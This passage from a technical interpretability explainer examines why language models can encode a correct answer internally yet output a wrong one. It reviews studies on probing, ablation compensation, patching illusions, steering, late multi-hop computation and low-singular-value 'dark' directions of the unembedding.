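Here Δ*D<sub>c</sub>* is the change in the component's own direct contribution, and the sum covers the changes it causes in later components. For the four heads in GPT-2 small, most of the effect comes from the changes in later components.

Wang and colleagues also used this account to make the model fail. They inserted a sentence that repeated the right answer, such as "Mary had a good day", between the clause that introduces John and Mary and the one that ends in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model made this error in only 0.4 per cent of cases, so the added length was not the cause.

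In these errors, attribution might show Name Movers contributing to "John" even though the fault began in the earlier heads that direct the Name Movers' attention. This is a hypothesis, because Wang and colleagues didn't work out the full mechanism for the altered sentences. It illustrates why the component that contributes most to a wrong answer isn't always the one to repair.

### A case where the decoded quantities were not what the output used

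Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested a task with a known formula. The prompt gives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and the model must write the digit at that position when *N* is in base *B*:

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For 255 in base 16, the digits at positions 0 and 1 are both 15, and the digit at position 2 is 0. The textbook method calculates *B<sup>D</sup>*, divides *N* by it, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by *B*.

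Three 10-layer transformers, trained from scratch on numbers from 0 to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that were not in their training data.

In the probe results, the models seemed to follow the textbook steps in order. At the token for *D*, a linear probe recovered *B<sup>D</sup>* with an R² of 1.00 at layer 0 and the quotient *N*/*B<sup>D</sup>* with an R² of 0.96 at layer 2. At the position that produces the answer's second digit, a last-layer probe recovered the final answer with an R² of 0.94.

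The baselines already gave some reason for doubt. A linear regression on *N*, *B* and *D* alone had an R² of only 0.25 for *B<sup>D</sup>* and 0.50 for the quotient, well below the probes. But substantial decoding was also possible from the same networks before training, in some cases nearly as good as after training. For the quotient, training closed at most 32.8 per cent of the gap between the untrained network and a perfect score. An untrained network mixes its inputs in random non-linear ways, so a linear probe can use non-linear features that a regression on the three raw numbers lacks.

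The probes also had an easier test than the models. Each of the two held-out sets contained only five bases, and the researchers shuffled the examples before splitting them into training and test folds. The same base could therefore appear in both, and a probe might have partly memorised the values.

Darade and Thorat next blocked the output positions from attending to the *D* token. Blocking this attention in layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73.08 per cent, and blocking it in every layer reduced accuracy to 32.06 per cent. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 per cent. Most of the information that the output positions used from this token reached them in the early layers.

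To find out what information passed along this route, they replaced only what the output positions read from the *D* token, taking the replacement from a second prompt that differed in exactly one input. If the output positions were reading the quotient, changing any of the three inputs should change the answer.

| Input that differed in the second prompt | Kept the original answer | Gave the second prompt's answer |
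|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

So the output used the digit position from this token but not the quotient, even though the quotient could be decoded there. Patching layer 1 alone produced the second prompt's answer 67.63 per cent of the time, which suggests that several layers carried the digit position.

A broader search looked for small sets of attention routes that were enough for the task. The sets it found included about a fifth of the candidate connections and kept 93.40 per cent accuracy. These sets carried *N*, *B* and *D* to the output positions mostly by separate routes.

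The researchers didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the models may still do something like the textbook calculation there. The networks are also small and answer correctly, so this isn't a case of a model failing to output an answer it encodes. But the result shows that a probe can find the right quantity at a token even when the output reads different information from that token.

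### When later components compensate for an ablation

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the Name Movers at once, the margin dropped by only 5 per cent because other heads began copying the right name. They selected eight of these backup heads, several of which had behaved differently before the ablation.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced each layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then compared the direct contributions of all later layers before and after the change.

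Part of the compensation came from later attention layers. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 added more to the top token's logit. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower this logit but lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later attention layers and MLPs together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. If an attention layer contributes 2.0 to the logit and later layers restore 1.4, ablating that layer lowers the logit by only 0.6.

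In the formula above, compensation means that the later changes have the opposite sign from the component's own, so a large direct effect can shrink to a small total one. A relay such as the four heads in GPT-2 small can show the opposite pattern, with almost no direct effect but a large total one. McGrath and colleagues saw both patterns. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, and the two measures of importance disagreed in most layers.

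Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, can't be the only cause of the backup behaviour. Wang and colleagues had suggested it as a possible cause, but McGrath and colleagues' model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

If a model writes "4" when the count is 3, ablating a head that promotes "4" may not correct the error, even if that head normally helps cause it, because later components may compensate. The analyst can check for this by recalculating the later components' contributions in the ablated run, or by holding those components at their original outputs.

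### When patching a direction activates a dormant path

Patching can also make an unused direction look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number *x* through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit holds *x* but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third carries *x* to the output.

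Suppose the source input is 3 and the target input is 1. The target's hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Patching along an equal mixture of the first two units changes it to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3, matching the source's. The patch succeeds even though neither of those units normally carries *x* to the output. It adds part of the first unit's difference in *x* to the second unit, which activates a path that the network doesn't normally use.

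The first unit is like a decodable answer that the model ignores. An analyst searching for the direction with the largest effect on the output could find one that combines that answer with an unrelated direction that moves the margin, and wrongly conclude that the model uses the answer.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the names task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Their score is the fraction of the margin that a patch removes:

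$$1 - \frac{M_{\text{patched}}}{M_{\text{original}}}$$

A score of 100 per cent means the margin is zero, and a higher score means the wrong name is ahead. Makelov and colleagues compared a direction inside the layer 8 MLP with one in the residual stream after that layer. For each direction, they repeated the patch after removing the part that can't affect the relevant later computation.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
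|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction had a substantial effect, but patching the whole MLP did not reduce the margin. This MLP has 3,072 hidden units and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state can't affect anything later. Removing the part of a direction that lies in those dimensions should not weaken it if it carries the signal, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect, which supports the view that the model uses it.

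Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the examples from real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the first point for their toy network, where rotating the hidden units turns the supposedly false direction into the genuine one.

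The comparison is useful even without an agreed definition of an illusion. If patching a direction changes the output but patching the whole component doesn't, the component's normal variation doesn't change the output on those prompts. The direction could still have a real effect that another part of the component cancels. Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation unlikely as a general explanation, because their results suggest that most MLP layers between two communicating components contain directions that give this patching result.

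### Whether lens accuracy predicts where steering works

Steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden state to make a particular answer more likely. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the logit lens can predict when steering works. For each concept, the steering vector was the average hidden state on prompts with the target answer minus the average on the other prompts. Lens accuracy was the share of prompts on which the lens ranked the right token first.

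Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest rise in the target's probability from steering (ρ = 0.86 to 0.91 in five models). A trained probe was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that steering works when a concept lines up with the model's output matrix, and that it is not enough for a probe to be able to separate the concept. High accuracy from the first layer may also mean that the probe relied on cues in the prompt's wording.

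The correlation is inflated by concepts that the lens can't read at all, most of which can't be steered either. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though still at least 0.84 in three other models. In a comparison of five more varied tasks, it was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

Depth also explains part of the result, because lens accuracy and steering effects both rise in late layers. Controlling for layer reduced the correlation within tasks from 0.78 to 0.51. In some tasks, lens accuracy was a poor predictor of steering effects. For grammatical gender, the lens was right on half the prompts, but steering hardly raised the probability of "she", which was already about 0.4. For geography, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy had 0.1 per cent of the effect of steering at the best layer.

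High lens accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to where an intervention might work, but the model may still use the information even if steering fails. In Batson's multiplication experiment, patching was fully effective at a layer where the lens had barely begun to change. A steering vector built from averages may also miss the direction that later layers use.

The method may be of little use when a model answers wrongly. On the prompts that Gemma-2-2B got wrong, the lens ranked the right token first at most 17 per cent of the time, even at each task's best layer.

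### From a measured pattern to a likely cause

Villuri and colleagues also measure whether the margin can rank cases even when the written answers are no better than chance. For a model choosing between "7" and "5", the analyst calculates the logit of "7" minus the logit of "5" on every prompt and tests whether this margin tends to be higher when 7 is correct. The order of subtraction has to stay the same across prompts. If the margin ranks cases well, the answer has reached the logits, even if the model writes "5" every time.

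The probe and the margin together help separate three possible causes: a constant offset in the logits, an output direction that misses the answer, and the absence of any linearly decodable answer. The table adds the direct contribution of the component that writes the decoded information and the total effect of changing that information. It applies only if the probe has passed its controls wherever it succeeds. Several causes can occur in the same model, so they are hypotheses to test next.

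| Direct contribution | Probe at the answer position | Margin's ranking of cases | Total effect | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Fails, but works at an earlier token | Chance | Near zero | The answer doesn't reach the answer position, or the model computes it too late | Patch the earlier token at each layer and find out which later heads read it |
| Near zero | Works | Chance | Near zero | The output matrix barely reads the answer's direction, or the probe does part of the computation | Measure how strongly *W<sub>U</sub>* reads the direction, and probe for the answer's ingredients |
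| Near zero | Works | Good | Large | Later components carry the answer to the logits, where another token wins | Use path patching to find those components |
| Large, and changes with the correct answer | Works | Good | Large | The answer reaches the logits, but a constant push favours the competitor | Find contributions that stay the same for every answer, and test a constant correction to the margin |
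| Large | Works | Good or chance | Near zero after ablation | Later components compensate for the ablation or normally erase the output | Compare later contributions before and after the ablation |
| Near zero | Works | Chance | Large for one direction, near zero for the whole component | The patch activates a dormant path | Remove the direction's inert part and patch again |
| Near zero | Fails at every token | Chance | Near zero | The model hasn't computed the answer, or encodes it non-linearly | Try a small non-linear probe with a control task, and repeat the analysis on easier prompts |

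## When the answer stays at another token position or is computed too late

If a probe finds the correct answer at an earlier token but not at the answer position, attention has not carried it there. Either no head attends to that token, or the heads that do run before the answer has formed.

Questions with several steps add a second timing constraint. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can identify the performer, John Lennon, at the word "Imagine", move that result to the last token, and look up his spouse there. Suppose the performer appears in layer *l*, a head in layer *k* moves the result, and an MLP in layer *r* looks up the spouse. This route works only if

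$$l < k \le r$$

If the performer first appears in layer 20 but the MLPs that store facts about marriages are in layers 8 to 18, the model can't look up the performer's spouse, even if it correctly completes "The spouse of John Lennon is". The grid would then show "John Lennon" but not "Yoko Ono", so the model would have encoded an intermediate result but not the answer.

### A transformer that moves its answer between positions

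*A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, includes an analysis of a small transformer in which the transfer works. The transformer has three layers of three heads each and no MLPs. A typical prompt contains the rules "P implies T" and "T implies S", the fact that P is true, and a question about S. The model outputs a proof, and the researchers traced the proof's first token, here "P", as the answer.

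The model starts its reply a few tokens after the S in the question. A linear classifier applied to the state at this S after layer 2 identified the proof's first token on more than 97 per cent of 5,000 test problems. In layer 3, the last layer, the heads at the answer position put over 90 per cent of their attention on the S. So the answer forms at the S, and layer 3 moves it to the answer position.

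When the queried variable depends on two others joined by "and" or "or", the layer 3 heads instead attend to the rules and facts, and give the queried variable less than 5 per cent of their attention. A classifier trained to find the answer at the queried variable was 94 per cent accurate on its training set but only about 27 per cent accurate on new problems.

Layer 2 produces a signal at the queried variable that determines where the layer 3 heads attend. The researchers estimated this signal by averaging layer 2's attention output over 1,000 problems of the simpler kind. When they subtracted the average on 500 such problems, the model consistently began the proof for the other set of rules in the prompt. The correct answer must still have been decodable at the S, because subtracting the same vector from every state preserves the differences between problems. The intervention therefore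 prevented the answer from being moved to the position where the model needed it.

The reverse intervention shows that attention to the right token isn't enough. Adding the signal on the "and/or" problems moved more than 95 per cent of layer 3's attention to the queried variable. But on more than 90 per cent of these problems, the model did not output the first token of the simpler chain, presumably because that token had never been computed there.

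Pretrained models may not store the answer at the question. In Gemma-2-9B, the same study found heads that move information about the relevant rule from the queried variable to the answer position, where later heads look up the facts and choose the answer. In such a model, a probe's failure to find the answer at the queried variable does not indicate a fault.

### Patching a state from one position to another

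Failed transport should produce three results. The grid shows the answer at an earlier token *s*, probes at the answer position *p* do no better than their controls, and copying the state from *s* to *p* makes the model output the answer. If the copied state comes from layer *l* and replaces the state at layer *k*, the patch is

$$h_p^{k} \leftarrow h_s^{l}$$

With *k* = *l*, the patch changes only the position. With *s* = *p* and *k* < *l*, it keeps the position and lets more layers process the patched state.

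*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* used a patch of the first kind between a run in which the model reasoned in writing and a run in which it had to answer immediately. The researchers copied the state at each token of the written reasoning to the last prompt token of the immediate-answer run, in the same layer. They included reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, because a state from partway through can still produce the right one.

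This study patched layers 27, 29 and 31 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. A successful patch this close to the output may only mean that the answer was the next word of the reasoning.

Copying a whole state can also fail for irrelevant reasons, because it erases information already computed at the answer position, such as the fact that the reply should be a number. Patching only the answer's direction avoids this. As a control, the analyst can copy the state from a prompt with a different answer, which should make the model output that other answer.

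### Both numbers present, but not their sum

Sometimes no other token position holds an answer that could be moved to the answer position. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, was placed between the question and the answer position.

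The logit lens showed the first number mostly at the early dots and the second at later ones. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer position. When it answered incorrectly, the logit lens could still decode both numbers but not the sum. The researchers conclude that the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

This case differs from one in which a model encodes the right answer and doesn't output it. No state in the grid showed 80, so finding 74 and 6 at the filler tokens is not enough to say that the model "had the answer". The evidence that the sum was absent is weaker than the evidence for the two numbers. In correct examples the sum appears only close to the output, so its absence when the output is wrong is not surprising. A Jacobian lens gave nearly the same results as the logit lens, but both read states through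 the unembedding. Brauer and colleagues note that both would therefore miss a sum stored in directions the unembedding doesn't read.

To test whether the model uses what it stores at the filler tokens, the researchers replaced the keys and values that later positions read from those tokens with ones from another question. On questions that add one fact to a given number, with 100 dots, this raised the other question's answer from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model output that answer 13 per cent of the time.

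They also checked whether the positions found with the lens were the ones that mattered. In the two-fact task, replacing the whole filler region raised the other question's answer by 70 ranks. Replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was often decodable raised it by 65 ranks, while replacing the remaining 41 raised it by 12 ranks.

### Two-step questions and back-patching

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for computation that comes too late. The study tested six Llama and Pythia models on questions like the one about the performer of "Imagine". It selected as failures the questions where the model got each step right separately but not the two combined.

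Biran and colleagues read the hidden states with Patchscopes, which inserts a state into another prompt and has the model generate a description of it. They could decode the intermediate person or thing at the end of the first step in 41 to 78 per cent of failures. They report that it generally appeared later in failures than in successes. In Llama 3 8B, it first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in failures and 8.9 in successes. But the difference was only 0.2 layers in Llama 2 7B, and in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in failures.

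In their main test, back-patching, they ran the prompt, saved the state from one layer, then ran the prompt again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. If the first step had finished too late, the model would now have more layers in which to use its result. Depending on the model and position, at least one back-patch produced the right answer in between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures.

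That figure is an upper limit on what patching the same pair of layers for every question could achieve, because a question counted as repaired if any pair worked. A 32-layer model has about 500 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed 63 per cent of the time. Real patches aren't independent, and in Llama 2 13B the successful ones at the last token mostly moved states from upper to lower layers, as the explanation predicts. A stronger test would choose the pair of layers on one set of questions and apply it to another. Biran and colleagues say back-patching is not a practical way to run a model, because only some patches work.

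Lateness also doesn't explain all the failures. In 33 to 65 per cent of them, the final answer was already decodable at the last prompt token, so it may have reached the answer position but scored lower than another token. However, Patchscopes can insert a late state into an early layer of the second prompt, which gives the model extra layers of computation there too, so some of these answers may have formed while the model was describing the state.

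Later studies support parts of this account. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) used questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. Llama-2-7B ranked the intermediate person, here Mozart's mother Maria, above the correct answer for 42.4 per cent of 568 questions about people.

The state at "mother" is the same as in the simpler prompt "Mozart's mother is", because later words can't affect it. In the upper layers, this state already favours "Maria". In the failures, the model read it strongly at around layer 28 of 32, which left only a few layers to look up Maria's spouse. Yu and colleagues only partly agree that the second step comes too late, because this late reading also raised the logit of the competing answer "Maria" more than that of "Leopold".

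*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) disputes the idea that models complete the steps in order, layer by layer. It suggests that back-patching compensates for weak recall in the early layers, making facts relevant to the final answer more likely to surface. On this view, a successful back-patch doesn't show that the first step finished too late. The best layers for patching vary between studies. In *Auto-Patching* (2025), which moved states back by five layers, accuracy was highest for states from layers 10 to 12 and lower for later ones.

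A model may also be unable to combine the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required combining two of them. Even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, no model reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models did not need to recall any from their weights. Much larger models can answer some two-step questions in a single pass. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) correctly answered 61 per cent of Brauer and colleagues' questions about a letter in the name of a city or element.

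When asked for a fact about a person in a photograph, a vision-language model must first recognise the person and then recall the fact. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) investigates this by taking MLP outputs from a text-only model whose prompt names the subject, inserting them into the vision-language model, and checking whether its answer changes to the text model's. It compares the results with back-patching and with inserting the outputs at random positions, which is a useful control for any search over many patches. The inserted outputs come from a slightly different network, though, because training on images has changed the vision-language model's text layers.

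### When patching a single position has no effect

A patch that has no effect doesn't prove that a position is unused. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a three-layer transformer that reasons in six latent steps, which are hidden vectors it produces in place of written reasoning. The model receives three numbers and calculates

$$s_2 = x_1x_2 + 1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

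For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value is 5 and the answer is 21. Liang and Pan changed one input, then restored individual states from the correct run. When they changed *x*<sub>3</sub>, restoring the state at any one latent step corrected none of the errors, while restoring the state at the answer position after layer 2 corrected all of them. The latent steps evidently don't carry *x*<sub>3</sub>, which reaches the answer position directly from the input.

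The results for *x*<sub>2</sub>, which affects the intermediate value, are harder to interpret. Restoring the marker before the first latent step corrected every error. Restoring the first step corrected about 80 per cent of them and the second about 70 per cent, but restoring the later steps had no effect. Yet a probe could read the intermediate value almost perfectly at all six steps.

Two experiments help explain this. In one, the researchers replaced the state at a single position with the state from a problem with the same *x*<sub>3</sub> but a different intermediate value. In the other, they blocked the answer position from attending to the latent steps and the markers around them, which reduced accuracy to 3.8 per cent. They then unblocked one position at a time.

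| Position | Output changed to the other problem's answer | Accuracy with only this position unblocked |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Step 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Step 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Step 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
| Step 6 | 0% | 28% |
| End marker | 0% | 4% |

Step 3 alone gave 94 per cent accuracy and step 4 alone gave 80 per cent, so the answer position can read the intermediate value from several steps. Replacing step 5 leaves the earlier copies in place, and the output rarely follows the new value. The start marker shows the opposite pattern because the answer position hardly reads it directly, but the latent steps build on it.

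An analyst who patches one token and sees no change should therefore patch all the tokens that hold the answer at the same time. This model normally answers correctly, so its redundancy is not a fault. With a modulus of 41 and longer sequences, the model's accuracy fell sharply and the late intermediate value could no longer be decoded from the latent steps. Patching between positions would not help in that case, because the model does not appear to have computed the value.

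### Repairs that test the diagnosis

Adding filler tokens can test whether the model had too little computation to finish. Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1 to 61.0 per cent on systems of equations, but only from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent on the two-fact sums. Filler before the question did not help, which fits the explanation that the model needed more computation, because those tokens can't attend to the question.

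Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute in, but information still passes through each layer only once on its way to the answer. An improvement with filler therefore suggests that the model needed more parallel computation, or more positions that can draw information from the question. It is weaker evidence that an intermediate result was computed too late. Written reasoning is a better test of that, because the model processes each result it has written from the first layer onwards. Looped models also send late results back through early layers, and *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines how later loops redirect retrieval in two-step questions.

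More latent steps don't help if the model hasn't learned to use them. Liang and Pan varied the number of latent steps from 1 to 20 on a version of the arithmetic task with 31 steps. Adding latent steps did not reliably make the model track more intermediate values, and it still encoded mainly the last one or two.

Yu and colleagues instead trained a new attention route. Their method runs the model once, then runs it again with layer 6 able to attend to the states that layer 6 and all later layers produced in the first pass. Across four models, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 6.5–11.5 per cent to 37.0–47.8 per cent. In the Mozart example, the last token attended after training to the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30, the route that was missing according to the diagnosis.

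These gains are measured against the original models, so some of the improvement may come from training on the task. A smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison because the researchers trained every model from scratch on the same addition problems. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 per cent accuracy without the new route and 93.8 per cent with it, while an ordinary two-layer transformer reached 92.5 per cent. Garcia also retrained attention in the counting study, but there the count can already be decoded at the answer position, so an improvement from retraining would not by itself show that the model had failed to move the count to that position.

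## When the answer lies in a direction the output matrix barely reads

An answer can also reach the answer position in time and still have little effect on the margin, because the unembedding barely responds to the direction that encodes it. A probe can still decode the answer from the final state.

The output matrix may barely read the answer's direction for two reasons, which need different tests. The direction may be orthogonal to *w<sub>a</sub>* − *w<sub>b</sub>*, the difference between the matrix's rows for the correct token and its competitor. Moving the state along it then changes both logits by the same amount, though it may change other tokens' logits a great deal. Alternatively, the whole unembedding may shrink the direction, so that moving along it hardly changes any logit.

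Most directions in a wide residual stream are orthogonal or nearly orthogonal to any given margin. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) shows this for questions with four options. The output matrix's rows for the four options span at most four dimensions, while the tested models' states have 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions. A change orthogonal to those four dimensions has no effect on the options' logits, however large it is. A choice among nine digits depends only on the differences between nine rows, which span at most eight of Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions.

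### Singular values and the dark space

To find the directions that the whole unembedding shrinks, the analyst computes its singular value decomposition:

$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i v_i^{\top}$$

The *v<sub>i</sub>* are directions in the residual stream at right angles to each other, and each *a<sub>i</sub>* is a pattern of changes across the vocabulary. All of these vectors have length 1. A step of length 1 along *v<sub>i</sub>* changes the logits by σ<sub>i</sub>*a<sub>i</sub>*, so the singular value σ<sub>i</sub> is the overall size of the change. The analyst should first multiply the columns of *W<sub>U</sub>* by the normalisation's learned weights and subtract the average row, because that row only shifts every logit equally.

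*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) calls the 5 per cent of these directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In Llama 2 13B, whose states have 5,120 entries, the dark space has 256 dimensions. The largest singular value is far above the rest and belongs to a direction that tracks how common each token is. The other values decline noticeably only at the very end, so the 5 per cent cutoff is a convention.

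The boundary is clearer in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) that the singular values of its output matrix drop close to zero at around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no effect on the logits.

If a direction has a small singular value in the unembedding matrix, the output can show little about it. As *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out, the singular value does not measure the direction's importance to the computation. Attention heads and MLPs read the stream through their own matrices, which may respond strongly to a direction that the unembedding shrinks.

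### What models use the dark space for

Cancedda found that the dark space supports attention sinks. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to attend somewhere. In Llama models, it usually attends to the first token. In Llama 2 13B, an early MLP writes a large and almost entirely dark vector at that token, and the last few layers erase it.

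To test this role, Cancedda removed the dark part of the states after a given layer, and the model's loss rose sharply. Swapping the dark parts between different texts at the same position did not cause the same increase. The swap leaves the first token unchanged because every text starts with the same special token. Removing the dark part only at the first token made the loss rise sharply again. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark space is to support attention sinks.

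Stolfo and colleagues found that some neurons in the last MLP layer regulate confidence using directions the unembedding barely reads. These neurons have large output weights but write almost entirely in those directions. Their output makes the final state longer, so the normalisation divides by a larger scale and all the logit differences shrink. If the scale doubles, a margin of −2 for the correct token over a wrong one becomes −1, and the wrong token goes from 7.4 times as likely as the correct one to 2.7 times.

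They measured this by fixing a neuron at its average activation, once with the scale free to change and once with it held constant. The effect on the loss was about the same in both cases for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but much smaller with a constant scale for the six confidence neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar signal in Gemma 2 2B, and that signal's effect on the spread of the output probabilities also shrank when the scale was frozen. A probe that reads the dark space may therefore be detecting the model's confidence. A change of scale alone can't put the wrong token ahead.

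More recent evidence suggests that the dark space also helps models use their context. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave models strings of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 again, and swapped the dark parts of the states between strings over four consecutive layers. They left the first token alone so that attention sinks would not affect the results. In Qwen3-8B, the swap reduced copying accuracy in the repeated half almost to zero for many choices of layers. As a control, they swapped enough directions from the middle of the singular-value range to do the same damage on ordinary text, and copying accuracy remained mostly intact.

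They also tested whether the model preferred a passage's answer when the passage contradicted well-known facts. On one dataset, Qwen3-8B normally preferred the passage's answer in 88 per cent of cases. Shuffling the dark parts among the passage's tokens in layers 20 to 23 reduced this to 22 per cent, while the control reduced it to 81. When the model answered questions about cities without a passage, shuffling the dark parts reduced accuracy only from 100 to 99 per cent, while the control reduced it to 83. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the preference for the passage's answer fell from 83 to 65 per cent.

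So Qwen3-8B relies on something in the dark space to use a passage, but this doesn't show that the answer itself is stored there. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest that the dark space may help direct attention, but say that the mechanism is not fully understood.

### Why a small singular value is not enough

A dark direction, meaning one with a small singular value in the unembedding matrix, can still determine which of two almost equally likely tokens the model predicts. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model split evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit slightly and lowering the other by the same amount changes the prediction. The same change to two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect on the prediction, even though both changes contribute equally to a singular value.

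Xu tested this in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families by replacing the dark part of the final state with its average. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. It also raised the loss several times as much. However, it altered the prediction more than the random changes did in only 47 to 68 per cent of texts, depending on the model. Xu traces the effect to the leading candidate tokens, which differ from each other along the dark directions much more than typical pairs of tokens do.

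An analyst who finds the answer in the dark space therefore can't assume that it has no effect on the margin. The analyst has to calculate the dot product of the answer's direction with the margin direction *u* separately.

### The counting study

Garcia's study is the most detailed argument that a model can encode an answer in a direction the output matrix barely reads. This preprint by a single independent researcher covers Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M, with further tests on Qwen3-14B. The main dataset has 4,320 passages that mention an animal 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12 times. The passages vary in length, spacing of the mentions and number of other animals. The tests that alter the model mostly use counts from 1 to 9, so that the answer is a single token.

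In Qwen3-8B, a linear regression on states averaged over the animal's mentions had an R² of up to 0.997. At the last prompt token, R² was at least 0.99 from layer 2 onwards. Garcia measured the cosine similarity between the regression's weight vector and the unembedding rows for the numbers. Its absolute value averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 in any layer. At the last prompt token, it was at most 0.014.

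The logit lens was much less accurate than the probe. Choosing among the numbers 1 to 20, its accuracy on the averaged states peaked at 23.4 per cent, at layer 21. At the last prompt token, its accuracy peaked at 41.6 per cent in layer 26 and ended at 38.6 per cent. Garcia concludes that the model encodes the count in a direction that the digit rows don't read.

Garcia tested this by changing different parts of Qwen3-8B. One test retrained only the unembedding's nine digit rows (36,864 weights), and another lengthened these rows without changing their directions. A third left the unembedding unchanged and trained small additions to the attention layers' query and value matrices (7.67 million weights in total). For comparison, Garcia also used a probe to read the count and forced the model to output it.

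| Change to Qwen3-8B | Choosing among nine digits | Choosing among all tokens | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
| Digit rows retrained | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Digit rows made three times as long | 26.8% | 26.5% | not given |
| Attention retrained | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| Probe's count written directly | 98.7% | not given | 96.0% |

The test with longer rows used a separate set of prompts, on which the unmodified model also scored 26.8 per cent among the digits. The 60.3 per cent for retrained rows comes from a version trained to score the correct digit above the leading non-digit token as well as the other digits.

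### What the cosines show

The expected size of the cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\cos| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

This is 0.0125 for 4,096 dimensions, and Garcia's own random baseline was 0.013. The probe's weight vector is therefore about as close to the digit rows as a random vector. Garcia accepts this but replies that features the model does output have higher cosines. A probe for the token the model was about to predict had a cosine of 0.115, and probes for the answer letters on MMLU had cosines of 0.31 to 0.48.

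These controls show that high dimensionality doesn't force every cosine to be tiny. But a probe trained to predict the model's output will naturally learn a direction close to the output rows, so the controls don't show that a low cosine causes wrong answers.

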